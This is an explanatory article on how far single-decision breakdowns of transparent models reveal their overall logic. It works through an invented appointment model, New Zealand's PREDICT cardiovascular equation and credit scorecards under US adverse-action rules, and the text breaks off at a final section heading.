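# Whether explanations of single decisions reflect the overall logic of an interpretable model

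## What it means for one explained decision to reflect a whole model

A transparent model is a predictive model whose full calculation a person can write out and read. Short regressions, additive models and shallow decision trees are the usual examples. Lenders use them to estimate a borrower's chance of defaulting, and doctors use them to estimate a patient's chance of falling ill. Because the calculation is open, anyone can split a single prediction into amounts credited to its inputs, so a patient can see how much of a high risk comes from age and how much from blood pressure. Many people who encounter such a model see only the split for their own case. Researchers disagree about how much that split reveals about the rest of the model.

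A model's overall logic is the function it computes over all possible inputs, including combinations of values it has never been given. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares an explanation to a summary statistic. Like an average, an explanation compresses a large object into a few numbers, and people misread those numbers unless they know what question they were computed to answer.

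### A two-input example

Suppose a clinic wants to know which patients are likely to miss an appointment. An invented model with two inputs, the days a patient has waited since booking and the number of appointments that patient missed before, is enough to show the arithmetic. The model first computes a score:

score = −2.0 + 0.05 × days waited + 0.6 × earlier misses

A score can be any number, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the model uses a link function to convert between them. (Strictly, the link function converts a probability to a score, and its inverse converts a score to a probability.) *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual logistic form, in which the probability equals 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The score is then the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of missing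 to the chance of attending.

A patient who has waited 30 days and missed three earlier appointments has a score of −2.0 + 1.5 + 1.8 = 1.3, which converts to a probability of 79 percent. Breaking this score down into contributions from each input requires a baseline, the reference case or average from which to measure. If the clinic's average patient has waited 20 days and missed one appointment, the baseline score is −0.4. An input's contribution is the amount of the score credited to it. For a linear model, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the input's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. Waiting time contributes 0.05 × (30 − 20) = 0.5 and earlier misses contribute 0.6 × (3 − 1) = 1.2. Adding these contributions to the baseline score gives 1.3.

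Suppose a clerk mistyped the wait, and it was actually 10 days. The table shows the recomputed score and the effect of the same correction for a patient with six earlier misses.

| Patient | Baseline | Waiting time | Earlier misses | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, 3 misses | −0.4 | +0.5 | +1.2 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 10 days, 3 misses | −0.4 | −0.5 | +1.2 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 30 days, 6 misses | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.0 | 3.1 | 96% |
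| 10 days, 6 misses | −0.4 | −0.5 | +3.0 | 2.1 | 89% |

The correction lowers both scores by 1.0 and does not change the contribution of earlier misses. It lowers the predicted probability by about 21 percentage points for one patient and 7 for the other, because the logistic curve flattens near its ends. A contribution therefore has a fixed meaning only on the score scale, where contributions add.

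It also has meaning only relative to its baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common baselines, including a case with every input at zero, the population average and a sample of real cases. With the zero baseline, the first patient's wait contributes 1.5 and the earlier misses 1.8. The score is still 1.3, but waiting now accounts for 45 percent of the credited total, up from 29 percent.

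### Adding up, foretelling a change, limiting other cases

People expect three things of a breakdown, often without separating them. Its parts should add up to the prediction. It should let them predict what happens when someone changes or corrects an input. And it should let them rule out some ways the model might treat other people's cases.

Adding up is the easiest property to check. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call it local accuracy. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call it completeness and define it as contributions that sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. A useless breakdown can pass this test. If a clinic credited the whole 1.7 above baseline to waiting time and nothing to earlier misses, its breakdown would still add up.

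A feature's contribution is not enough to predict how changing that feature would affect the score. The patient's contribution of 0.5 for waiting is how much the score would fall if the wait dropped to the average. A 10-day wait would lower the score further, by 1.0 in total. A patient who waited 20 days, the average, has a contribution of zero, but each extra day would still raise that patient's score by 0.05.

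These slips are easy to repair in a linear model, where dividing the contribution by the distance from the average gives the weight (except when that distance is zero). They are harder to repair in a nonlinear model. Suppose a step replaces the straight line for waiting time, so that any wait above 20 days adds 1.5 to the score and any other wait adds 0.5. If half the clinic's patients waited more than 20 days, waiting still adds 1.0 on average. The baseline stays at −0.4, and the patient who waited 30 days receives the same breakdown, with 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 for waiting. The clerk's correction to 10 days also gives the same score under both models. But if the wait is corrected to 22 days, the linear model's score drops from 1.3 to 0.9, while the stepped model's score stays at 1.3.

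Bilodeau and colleagues study methods whose contributions add up and which, in a model without interactions, credit each input as if it stood alone. They prove that for moderately rich classes of model, such as ordinary neural networks, users cannot rely on these contributions to predict how the output responds to a changed input any better than random guessing. Raising an input with a positive contribution may not raise the output, and an input with a zero contribution may still affect it. This is partly because requiring contributions to add up ties each one to the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the case being explained. Linear models are among the exceptions to the result. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that took contributions near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

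Limiting what the model could do in other cases is the most demanding of the three. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if, roughly, it rules out some model behaviour on other cases that the prediction alone would leave possible. The paper's simplest counterexample is an "explanation" that repeats the prediction. Telling the patient that the risk is 79 percent because the model's output is 79 percent is perfectly faithful to the model but gives the patient no new information.

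At the other extreme, a breakdown can reveal the whole model. If the patient knows that the clinic's score is linear, and knows the two averages, they can calculate the weights, 0.05 and 0.6, from the contributions of 0.5 and 1.2, and the constant, −2.0, from the total. From this one explained case, they can then calculate the model's output for any patient. Günther and colleagues similarly show that one prediction and one gradient (the list of rates at which the output changes with each input) fully determine a linear function.

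That inference depends on knowing that the score is linear. An additive model keeps the sum but lets each input enter through its own curve or table, called a shape function, and that is enough to make the inference fail. Günther and colleagues study additive models whose shape functions are decision trees of unlimited depth. They explain these models with SHAP, a method that credits each input with its average effect over all orders in which inputs can be revealed. In an additive model, SHAP recovers every contribution exactly. Yet they prove that the explanation of one case does not restrict the model's outputs for any finite sample of other cases, because a deep enough tree can take one value at 30 days and any value at all right next to it.

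The theorem assumes continuous inputs, so two cases almost never share an exact value. This assumption matters a good deal in practice. A clinic that counts waits in whole days will have many patients at 30, and an additive model gives all of them the same 0.5 for that wait. One patient's breakdown therefore constrains the scores of the others. It doesn't show what a wait of 29 or 31 days would contribute unless something else is known about the curve.

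### One case, one part, and the world outside

"Waiting added 0.5 to this patient's score" explains one prediction, while "each day of waiting adds 0.05 to anyone's score" explains one piece of the model across all inputs. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, call the first kind of explanation instance-local and the second structure-local. Guidotti and colleagues make a similar distinction for linear models, where the weights give the global explanation and the weights multiplied by a case's values give the local one. In their toy example of Covid diagnosis, an additive model gives lung capacity a positive weight overall but a negative contribution for the patient they examine, and neither figure is a mistake.

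Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) observe in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* that someone who understands a whole model can explain any one of its predictions, while understanding the whole from single predictions requires pooling many cases. But knowing what each part of a model does is not enough to understand the whole. Merry and colleagues imagine a reader who knows how a model turns age into one risk factor and blood pressure into another. That reader cannot yet compute anyone's risk, because the model might add the two factors, multiply them, or use an interaction term, a part of the score that depends on both inputs jointly. In the clinic, long waits might matter only for patients who have missed appointments before, and describing the effects of waits and missed appointments separately would not reveal this.

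Size also matters, because a large model can be hard to understand as a whole even when each decision is easy to follow. Merry and colleagues consider a regression with 10,000 inputs, where one sentence can describe each weight and "they all add up" correctly describes how they combine. They doubt that this amounts to an explanation for most audiences, unless the inputs fall into groups that people recognise. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had earlier made a similar point about decision trees. A person may follow one case from root to leaf in a few steps even though the whole tree is far too large to take in.

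An explanation can be correct about the model but wrong about the world. As Merry and colleagues write, "A model can be inherently explainable but wrong." When a change in the waiting time moves the clinic's model from 79 to 57 percent, the 57 percent is a fact about the equation. Long waits may go with a specialist unit that is hard to reach, in which case giving this patient an earlier slot would do little for attendance. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, whose weight in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Each weight accurately describes its own model, but at most one of the signs can match the actual effect of vaccination.

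Chen and colleagues show that the breakdown of a prediction can mainly reflect either the model or the data, depending on how it is computed. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. One version of SHAP ignores correlations between inputs when it averages, and it gives body mass index no credit because the model does not use it. Another version takes those correlations into account and gives body mass index some credit. Chen and colleagues argue that the first version suits a refused loan applicant, who wants to know what the bank's model responds to. In their test on loan data, resetting inputs to the average in the order given by the first version cut the predicted log-odds of default far more than following the second version's order. They argue that the second version suits a biologist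 looking for the genes behind a drug response, who cares little about one particular model. In a simulation, it found more of the right genes than the first.

The word "faithful" is confusing because it has two senses. It usually means that an explanation matches the model's computation. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of the reasons that language models give for their own answers, uses it for an explanation that helps an observer predict behaviour on related inputs. A breakdown can match the computation without helping a reader make such predictions, as happened with the stepped waiting time for any reader who assumed a straight line.

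### The dispute over interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for transparent models. It criticizes the practice of keeping an unreadable model and fitting a simpler one to imitate it. LIME, for example, fits a linear model to the original model's predictions at sampled points near one case. Rudin argues that such an imitation must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one would make the original unnecessary, and that if it is right nine times in ten, users cannot tell which explanations to trust. An imitation can also match the predictions for the wrong reasons. A model of reoffending might use only age and criminal history, but because both correlate with race in the data, an imitation could reproduce its outputs with a rule about race that the original never applies. In Rudin's view, interpretable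 models avoid this because they supply their own explanations, which are "faithful to what the model actually computes".

The reply is that an explanation can be faithful and may still reveal little about the rest of the model. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Rudin's own group. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) call a model "transparent" if outsiders can see all of it, and they aim to give refused applicants completely faithful reasons while revealing as little else as possible. Suppose a lender's rule refuses everyone with an income below 5,000, and a young applicant is given the reason "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". The model does refuse everyone who fits that description, so the reason is faithful by their definition, and it also settles the outcome for other applicants in that group. But age plays no part in the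 rule, so an applicant who waits until turning 21 and reapplies with the same income will be refused again.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) finds that, in typical settings with many inputs, an auditor who sees only single decisions and their explanations cannot tell whether the explanations are misleading.

The two sides are less opposed than they look, because they concern people with different information. Rudin's argument is strongest for someone who has the whole model. Anyone with the clinic's equation can recompute any patient's score and does not need to infer it from a breakdown. The reply concerns someone who has only the breakdown and gets little help from the model being readable elsewhere. Günther and colleagues conclude that this person must also know how simple the model is before drawing conclusions about other cases, and they consider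 even that necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. A clinic would lose nothing by publishing this information, but a lender whose business depends on a secret scoring rule has a reason to withhold it. Zhong and colleagues designed their method for such lenders.

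## How a heart-risk equation's breakdown moves when an input changes

The two inputs of the invented appointment model acted independently, which is rare in real models. PREDICT is an equation that New Zealand doctors use to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack, stroke or related event within five years. It fits on one page, yet some of its inputs change the effect of others. Pylypchuk, Wells and colleagues (2018) derived it in *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction equations in 400 000 primary care patients*, using data on 401,752 people aged 30 to 74 with no previous cardiovascular disease. Doctors and nurses assessed these patients' risk between 2002 and 2015, and 15,386 of the patients later had an event, according to national hospital and death records.

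Women and men have separate equations, each with 12 predictors and three interaction terms. Pylypchuk and colleagues included an interaction only if it was clinically plausible, appeared in the plotted data and passed a strict significance threshold. Continuous inputs such as age enter the equations linearly, so there are no shape functions to read. When the researchers sorted patients into ten groups by predicted risk, the average prediction was within half a percentage point of the observed risk in every group.

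Health New Zealand's *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment Data Standard* (2025) gives the version of the equation for current clinical software. This version adds body mass index and has somewhat different coefficients. Both documents print every coefficient, so anyone can recalculate a patient's risk by hand.

### From score to risk

PREDICT is a Cox model, a kind of regression for the time until an event. It works with the hazard, the rate at which events occur among people who have not yet had one. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between a patient's hazard and the hazard of a baseline patient:

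hazard = baseline hazard × e^score

A score of 0.7 therefore means about twice the baseline hazard, and contributions that add on the score scale multiply on the hazard scale.

The baseline comes from centring, or subtracting the average from each continuous input before multiplying by its coefficient. In the women's equation, the averages are 56.1 years for age, 129 mmHg for systolic blood pressure, 3.73 for the ratio of total to HDL cholesterol, and 2.99 for the deprivation quintile of the patient's neighbourhood (5 is the most deprived). Yes-or-no inputs count as 1 or 0. The score is therefore zero for a European woman who is at all four averages, has never smoked, takes none of the listed medicines and has no diabetes, atrial fibrillation or family history of early heart disease. She is a hypothetical reference point, because real quintiles are whole numbers.

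The equation puts this woman's chance of getting through five years without an event at 0.98317. Any other woman's risk follows from her score:

risk = 1 − 0.98317^(e^score)

At a score of zero this gives 1.7 percent.

### Twenty more points of blood pressure

The example patient is an invented European woman of 66 who has never smoked. She lives in a quintile 4 neighbourhood, has a systolic pressure of 140 and a cholesterol ratio of 4.5, and takes medication to lower her blood pressure. Her record wrongly lists diabetes. The table breaks down her score as recorded, then with a systolic pressure of 160, then with the pressure back at 140 and the diabetes entry corrected. It omits inputs that contribute zero in all three cases.

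| Term | As recorded | Pressure 160 | Diabetes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.746 | +0.746 | +0.746 |
| Deprivation | +0.109 | +0.109 | +0.109 |
| Diabetes | +0.545 | +0.545 | 0 |
| Systolic pressure | +0.150 | +0.423 | +0.150 |
| Cholesterol ratio | +0.095 | +0.095 | +0.095 |
| Blood pressure medication | +0.340 | +0.340 | +0.340 |
| Age × diabetes | −0.220 | −0.220 | 0 |
| Age × pressure | −0.048 | −0.135 | −0.048 |
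| Medication × pressure | −0.047 | −0.134 | −0.047 |
| **Score** | **1.670** | **1.770** | **1.345** |
| **Five-year risk** | **8.62%** | **9.48%** | **6.31%** |

Raising her pressure by 20 changes three rows. The pressure row rises by 0.273, the age × pressure row falls by 0.087, and the medication × pressure row falls by 0.086. The score therefore rises by only 0.100, which raises the hazard by about 10 percent. Someone who looked only at the pressure row would have expected an increase of 31 percent.

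The appointment patient could find a weight by dividing a row by the input's distance from its average. Doing the same with this patient's pressure row gives 0.0137 per mmHg, which is the correct coefficient but not the rate at which her log hazard rises with pressure. That rate is 0.0137 − 0.0044 − 0.0043, or about 0.0050, because she is older than average and takes medication. For an untreated woman of 40, the rate is 0.0208, and the same 20 mmHg would raise the hazard by 52 percent.

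Health New Zealand tells software suppliers to round the risk to the nearest whole number because it is statistically uncertain. A screen following this rule would show the 66-year-old a risk of 9 percent at either blood pressure, even though three rows of her breakdown would differ.

Because of the interaction terms, the rate for blood pressure in the current men's equation falls with age for a man on blood pressure medication and reaches zero at about 78. Past that age, a higher pressure slightly lowers the predicted risk, which no breakdown for a younger patient would show. The developers' data included no patients over 74, but Health New Zealand considers the equation reasonably accurate up to 79 and has doctors enter anyone older as 80, with a warning that the result is only approximate.

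### Correcting the diabetes entry

Removing the diabetes entry sets both the diabetes row and the age × diabetes row to zero. The first change lowers the score by 0.545, and the second raises it by 0.220 because that row was negative. The net drop of 0.325 lowers the risk from 8.6 to 6.3 percent. A patient who subtracted only the diabetes row would have expected 5.1 percent.

The size of this correction depends on age. The diabetes coefficient applies to a woman of average age, and the interaction term adjusts it for everyone else. At 40, the same correction would lower the score by 0.904. In Pylypchuk and colleagues' worked example of a 55-year-old woman with diabetes, the age × diabetes term has the opposite sign, adding 0.025 to her score because she is slightly younger than average.

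A change in score must also be converted to a change in risk. The next table applies the same correction to three women aged 66, so each woman's score falls by 0.325.

| Woman aged 66 | With diabetes entry | Corrected | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| European, quintile 1, never smoked, pressure 120, cholesterol ratio 3, no medication | 3.3% | 2.4% | 0.9 |
| The patient above | 8.6% | 6.3% | 2.3 |
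| Māori, quintile 5, current smoker, pressure 150, cholesterol ratio 5, on blood pressure medication | 26.6% | 20.0% | 6.6 |

The hazard falls by 28 percent for all three, but the third woman's risk drops by seven times as many percentage points as the first's. In the appointment example, the patient with the higher probability moved less. These results are consistent because the curves that convert scores to probabilities are flat at each end and steep in between in both models. In the heart-risk equation, the risk is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the accumulated hazard, 0.01697 × e^score. The slope of the risk with respect to the score is H × e^(−H), which is greatest when H equals 1, at a risk of 63 percent. The median predicted risk in the PREDICT data was 2.3 percent for women and 3.2 percent for men, so for nearly all patients, the same change in score alters the risk by more percentage points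 when the starting risk is higher.

In current practice, correcting a diabetes entry can change the breakdown even more. Health New Zealand lets doctors assess people with diabetes using either the general equation or a separate diabetes equation, which it considers more accurate because it includes kidney function, blood sugar and diabetes medicines. The diabetes equation has no interaction terms, and its baseline is an average woman with diabetes, whose five-year risk is 5.4 percent. Being a Pacific woman contributes −0.253 in that equation and +0.227 in the general one. If a doctor used the diabetes equation for a Pacific woman and then found that she did not have diabetes, the doctor would have to switch to the general equation, and the contribution of her ethnicity would change from negative to positive even though her recorded ethnicity had stayed the same.

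### Who gets the credit for an interaction

Giving each interaction its own row is accurate but awkward, because a patient who asks how much of her risk comes from diabetes gets two numbers. Giving her one number requires assigning the interaction term among the inputs that share it. The table shows three ways to do this for the 66-year-old's original record.

| Way of crediting | Age | Diabetes | Pressure | Medication | Separate interaction rows |
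|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions kept apart | 0.746 | 0.545 | 0.150 | 0.340 | −0.315 |
| Each interaction assigned to one input | 0.746 | 0.325 | 0.055 | 0.340 | none |
| Each interaction split evenly | 0.612 | 0.435 | 0.102 | 0.316 | none |

All three rows add up to the same score. The middle row credits age × diabetes to diabetes and both pressure interactions to pressure. The last row shows the SHAP values measured from PREDICT's own baseline, which split each interaction equally between its two inputs. The product of two centred inputs stays at zero until both are revealed, so the input revealed second gets the whole amount, and each input comes second in half of the possible orders.

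Only the middle row gives the right figure for the diabetes correction, 0.325. Correcting the patient's age to the average instead would lower the score by 0.479, and none of the three figures for age matches that. No other assignment could match both changes, because an interaction term vanishes when either of its inputs returns to baseline. The effect of each change therefore includes the whole term, so contributions that matched both would count it twice and no longer add up to the total.

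Merry and colleagues run into this difficulty in their account of PREDICT. They assign age × diabetes wholly to diabetes, noting that the total is unaffected, but they include medication × pressure in their formulas for both pressure and medication. Each formula fairly describes what its input does, but their formula for the whole model adds the two together and so counts medication × pressure twice. Applied literally, it would give the 66-year-old a score of 1.623, and raising her pressure by 20 would add 0.013 to that score instead of the 0.100 that PREDICT adds.

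### Why blood pressure medication raises the score

The equations include three kinds of medication that doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks and strokes, and taking two of them raises the predicted risk. In the women's equation, blood pressure medication has a coefficient of +0.340 and antithrombotic medication, which prevents clots, has one of +0.117. Lipid-lowering medication has a coefficient of −0.059, too small for the researchers to distinguish reliably from zero. The coefficients have the same signs in the men's equation.

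Suppose the 66-year-old, with her diabetes entry corrected, had a blood pressure of 160 before treatment and a predicted risk of 5.7 percent. Medication then lowered her blood pressure to 140, but her predicted risk rose to 6.3 percent. The lower pressure took 0.186 off the score, while the medication entry and its interaction together added 0.293.

Every number in that calculation is faithful to PREDICT, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the drug harmed her. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people they already consider to be at risk, often for reasons that the other inputs do not capture, so the coefficient reflects that extra risk. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) likewise notes that medication at a first assessment can stand in for relevant factors that nobody recorded. Pylypchuk and colleagues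 included medication because about a third of the patients were already taking some, which was one reason for their low average risk. They also suppose, optimistically by their own account, that one additional drug might cut risk by 25 percent. A reader who took the women's coefficient as a treatment effect would conclude that medication raises risk by 40 percent.

Van Geloven's slides for a seminar at ViCBiostat, an Australian biostatistics centre, use PREDICT to illustrate treatment as an input. The example is a 75-year-old woman who smokes and has a systolic pressure of 120, a cholesterol ratio of 1.1 and no other illnesses. If she is European and lives in a quintile 3 neighbourhood, the 2018 New Zealand equation gives her a risk of 8.7 percent without blood pressure medication and 12.5 percent with it.

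Merry and colleagues warn that the positive coefficient does not mean the drugs are harmful. But they read the negative medication × pressure term as evidence that treatment reduces the risk attached to each extra mmHg, and call this the clinically relevant finding. That inference seems hasty, because the interaction comes from the same patients and prescribing decisions as the main coefficient. A treated woman with a reading of 140 also probably had higher pressure before taking the drug, so her history differs from that of a woman with the same reading who has never needed treatment. The term may partly reflect a benefit of the drugs, but the equation cannot show how much.

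Health New Zealand asks that risk tools show patients the effect of interventions, including statins, blood pressure medicines and aspirin. A developer who did this by switching the medication input on and off would make blood pressure treatment look dangerous. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* avoids this problem by splitting the prediction into two parts. An ordinary, non-causal model estimates the patient's starting risk and may use current medication as a predictor. A separate component then adjusts that risk for proposed changes in treatment or risk factors, using estimates of their causal effects.

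### What a zero hides

The women's equation has 19 coefficients, counting each ethnic group and smoking category separately. The 66-year-old's breakdown has nine nonzero rows. If she knew the form of the equation and the averages, she could work out those nine coefficients and predict part of other women's PREDICT scores. She would learn nothing about the effect of smoking or atrial fibrillation, because both contribute zero to her score whatever their coefficients are. If her doctor had included the interactions in other rows, she would learn less, since a diabetes contribution of 0.325 does not show how much of it depends on her age.

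A wrong coefficient doesn't affect a patient's total when it is multiplied by zero, as a misprint in the official standard shows. Health New Zealand publishes four worked examples to help software suppliers check their calculators. One of them, Patient B, is an 82-year-old man with a body mass index of 23. His table lists the coefficient for an index of 40 or more as 0.799261, but the equation has 0.3799261. Because his index is below 40, the table multiplies the wrong number by zero and his total is correct. The same misprint appears in the Ministry of Health's *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment Data Standard* (2019). A supplier who copied the coefficient from the example would calculate Patient B's risk correctly but overstate the hazard of every man with an index of 40 or more by 52 percent. The standard also comes with a spreadsheet of further test cases, and any case with a man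 in that range would expose the error.

Correcting Patient B's age from 82 to 85 would not change any row in his breakdown, because software enters anyone over 80 as 80.

### Explaining the parts and how they combine

PREDICT is the main case study in Merry and colleagues' attempt to define when a model is inherently explainable. They object that people usually judge this by intuition, which gives a regulator nothing to check. They also hold that a list of contributions can serve as evidence for a claim about how the model behaves, but is not an explanation on its own because it contains no such claim.

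Merry and colleagues' criterion requires someone to divide the model's computation into parts and, for each part, to state a hypothesis about what it does and give evidence for it. For example, "Each additional year of age raises risk by 7 to 8 percent" is a hypothesis, and the age coefficient is the evidence. The hypotheses must cover every part of the model. Further hypotheses, also backed by evidence, must explain how the parts combine, until one covers the whole computation from inputs to output. For PREDICT, Merry and colleagues write 12 accounts of single predictors, four of groups (demographics, biomarkers, behaviour and other illness, treatment), and a final one of how the groups add up and how the score is converted to a risk. They conclude that PREDICT meets the criterion.

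The evidence may be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing a part and observing what changes. The paper defines a claim as verifiable if its intended audience accepts some method of checking it, so what counts as adequate evidence depends on the audience. The paper presents this as a strength because a statistician and a patient need different explanations. It also describes its readers as verifiers, whose acceptance of the case study would itself be evidence for the framework.

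Some of the PREDICT account fails such a check. Merry and colleagues give the hazard ratio for diabetes in women as about 2.04 at age 40 and 1.43 at age 70. The published coefficients give 2.47 and 1.27, so the effect of diabetes fades with age much faster than in their account. They also write that former smokers have a risk 15 to 25 percent higher than people who never smoked, but the evidence directly below that claim puts the difference at 8 or 9 percent. They drafted the account with generative AI and then checked it by hand. The sentence on how long the close review took still has a placeholder instead of the number of hours.

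PREDICT is still explainable, because the criterion requires that a valid explanation exist, and anyone with the coefficients can correct this one. But the errors show that an audience's acceptance of an explanation is weak evidence that it is valid unless someone in the audience redoes the arithmetic.

Merry and colleagues describe the criterion as sufficient but not necessary. A model that meets it is explainable, while a model that fails it may still be explainable in some other way. (One of their formal definitions says "iff", if and only if, which would make the condition necessary as well. Their discussion of the criterion explicitly rejects that reading.)

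Merry and colleagues' regression with 10,000 inputs can satisfy one half of the criterion without satisfying the other. Covering the parts is easy, but they call the statement that the parts all add up "explanatorily vacuous", because it only repeats that the model is linear. Grouping the inputs, as they do for PREDICT, may be impossible if software generated the inputs automatically. They expect anyone who claims that such a model is explainable to produce the grouping. They are not quite consistent themselves, calling the model explainable in theory at one point and not inherently explainable at another.

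For someone checking a single decision, though, the 10,000-input regression is in one way easier than PREDICT. Correcting one input changes only that input's contribution, by the coefficient times the size of the correction, whatever the other 9,999 values are. PREDICT has far fewer terms, but a woman who wants to know how correcting her diabetes entry will change her score also has to take her age into account.

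## Credit scorecards and the reasons given to refused applicants

A basic credit scorecard is simpler than the heart-risk equation because it only adds up points, so there are no interactions to divide between inputs. But a lender can still give different main reasons for the same refusal, because the ranking of reasons depends on the baseline. This affects what applicants in the United States read, since lenders there must give reasons when they refuse credit.

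### How a scorecard works

A scorecard divides each item on an application into bands and assigns points to each band. The lender adds up the points and approves the application if the total reaches a cut-off. A scorecard is therefore an additive model whose shape functions are short tables. A sample refusal letter in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Appendix C to Part 1002* says that the points come from the repayment histories of large numbers of customers. Lenders commonly fit a logistic regression to such histories, then rescale its coefficients and round them to whole points.

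The invented scorecard below has three items: the share of the applicant's credit limits in use, the average age of the applicant's accounts in completed years, and the number of enquiries in the past 12 months. An enquiry is another lender's check of the applicant's credit record, usually after an application for credit. The cut-off is 90 points.

| Credit use | Length of history | Recent enquiries |
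|---|---|---|
| Under 10%: 60 | 20 years or more: 75 | None: 40 |
| 10–29%: 45 | 10–19 years: 50 | One: 30 |
| 30–59%: 30 | 5–9 years: 30 | Two: 20 |
| **60–89%: 20** | **2–4 years: 15** | **Three or four: 10** |
| 90% or more: 0 | Under 2 years: 5 | Five or more: 0 |

Suppose an applicant has one three-year-old credit card with a $2,000 limit and a $1,400 balance. She has applied to four other lenders in the past year. Her bands, in bold, give her 20 + 15 + 10 = 45 points, and the lender refuses her.

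### Three baselines and three top reasons

To find the reasons, the lender subtracts her points on each item from a baseline and ranks the shortfalls.

| Baseline (credit use, history, enquiries) | Credit use | History | Enquiries | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum points (60, 75, 40) | 40 | **60** | 30 | 130 |
| Average of all applicants (35, 25, 32) | 15 | 10 | **22** | 47 |
| Average of applicants just above the cut-off (40, 28, 27) | **20** | 13 | 17 | 50 |

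Her main problem is history when the lender measures from the maximum, enquiries when it measures from the average applicant, and credit use when it measures from people who narrowly passed. The scorecard and her application are the same throughout. All three answers are exact, because the shortfalls in each row add up to the difference between the baseline's total (175, 92 or 95) and her 45. (With the signs reversed, the middle row is what SHAP would report if its baseline were the average applicant.)

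Comparing her points with the maximum shows where she lost the most, which depends heavily on how many points the scorecard offers for each item. The average applicant loses 50 points on history, 25 on credit use and 8 on enquiries, so this method would usually put history first, and applicants would learn little from it about how they differ from one another.

Comparing her with all applicants shows where she is weakest relative to the average applicant. Most have few recent enquiries, and she has four. Comparing her with people just above the cut-off shows what separates her from those who barely got the loan. This group scores lower than the average applicant on enquiries but higher on credit use, so her enquiries stand out less and her credit use stands out more.

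Switching from the second baseline to the third raises every applicant's credit use shortfall by 5 and history shortfall by 3, and lowers their enquiries shortfall by 5. Her top reason changed because the two comparison groups differ, although an applicant whose shortfalls were further apart would have kept the same top reason.

### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. Under the regulation, a lender that refuses consumer credit must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Stating only that the applicant missed the qualifying score would not be enough.

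The CFPB's official interpretation of this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, gives two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the items on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. The lender can also use any other method that gives "substantially similar" results to either. One of the sample letters introduces the reasons as those on which the applicant did not score well "compared with other applicants". This wording fits both methods, so the reader cannot tell which one the lender used.

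The agency does not name the comparison with maximum points, which would be hard to defend for this applicant. If the lender gives two reasons, both methods the agency names produce credit use and enquiries, though in different orders. The maximum-points method produces history and credit use, dropping enquiries, the top reason under the all-applicant method. A lender with three items on its scorecard could list them all. But the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant, so on a scorecard with 15 items the baseline can affect which reasons the applicant sees.

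Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, observe that neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly defines a principal reason, and that it is unclear whether lenders actually use the two named methods. They describe both methods as comparing an applicant's values with average values, and they worry that nobody can weigh a year of employment against $5,000 of income without choosing a rate of exchange. But under the interpretation, the methods compare points. A scorecard's points already set that rate, at least for predicting repayment, so the main choice left is the baseline.

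The interpretation also requires the reasons to relate to items that the lender actually scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see its connection with creditworthiness. If an application passes the scorecard but an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from that employee's review. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that also used a credit bureau's score to list the key factors that lowered it. Those factors do not count as reasons for the refusal, so one letter can contain two lists that explain two different models.

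These requirements still stood in late 2026, but the CFPB had withdrawn some of its guidance on them. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency told lenders in Circular 2022-03 that they must still disclose specific principal reasons when they use complex algorithms, including artificial intelligence. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) added that lenders could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons were not the real ones. The CFPB withdrew both circulars and 65 other documents in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

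The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that this did not change the statutes, the regulations or their official interpretations. The advice about checklists also remains in Appendix C, where the CFPB warns lenders that "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed" does not satisfy the rule.

In 2026 Regulation B changed in areas other than refusal reasons. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule in effect since 21 July, concerns lending practices with discriminatory effects, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. In August, after the rule took effect, the official interpretation still named the same two methods. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a lawsuit filed against the changes on 29 October, which does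 not concern refusal reasons either.

### What a reason leaves out

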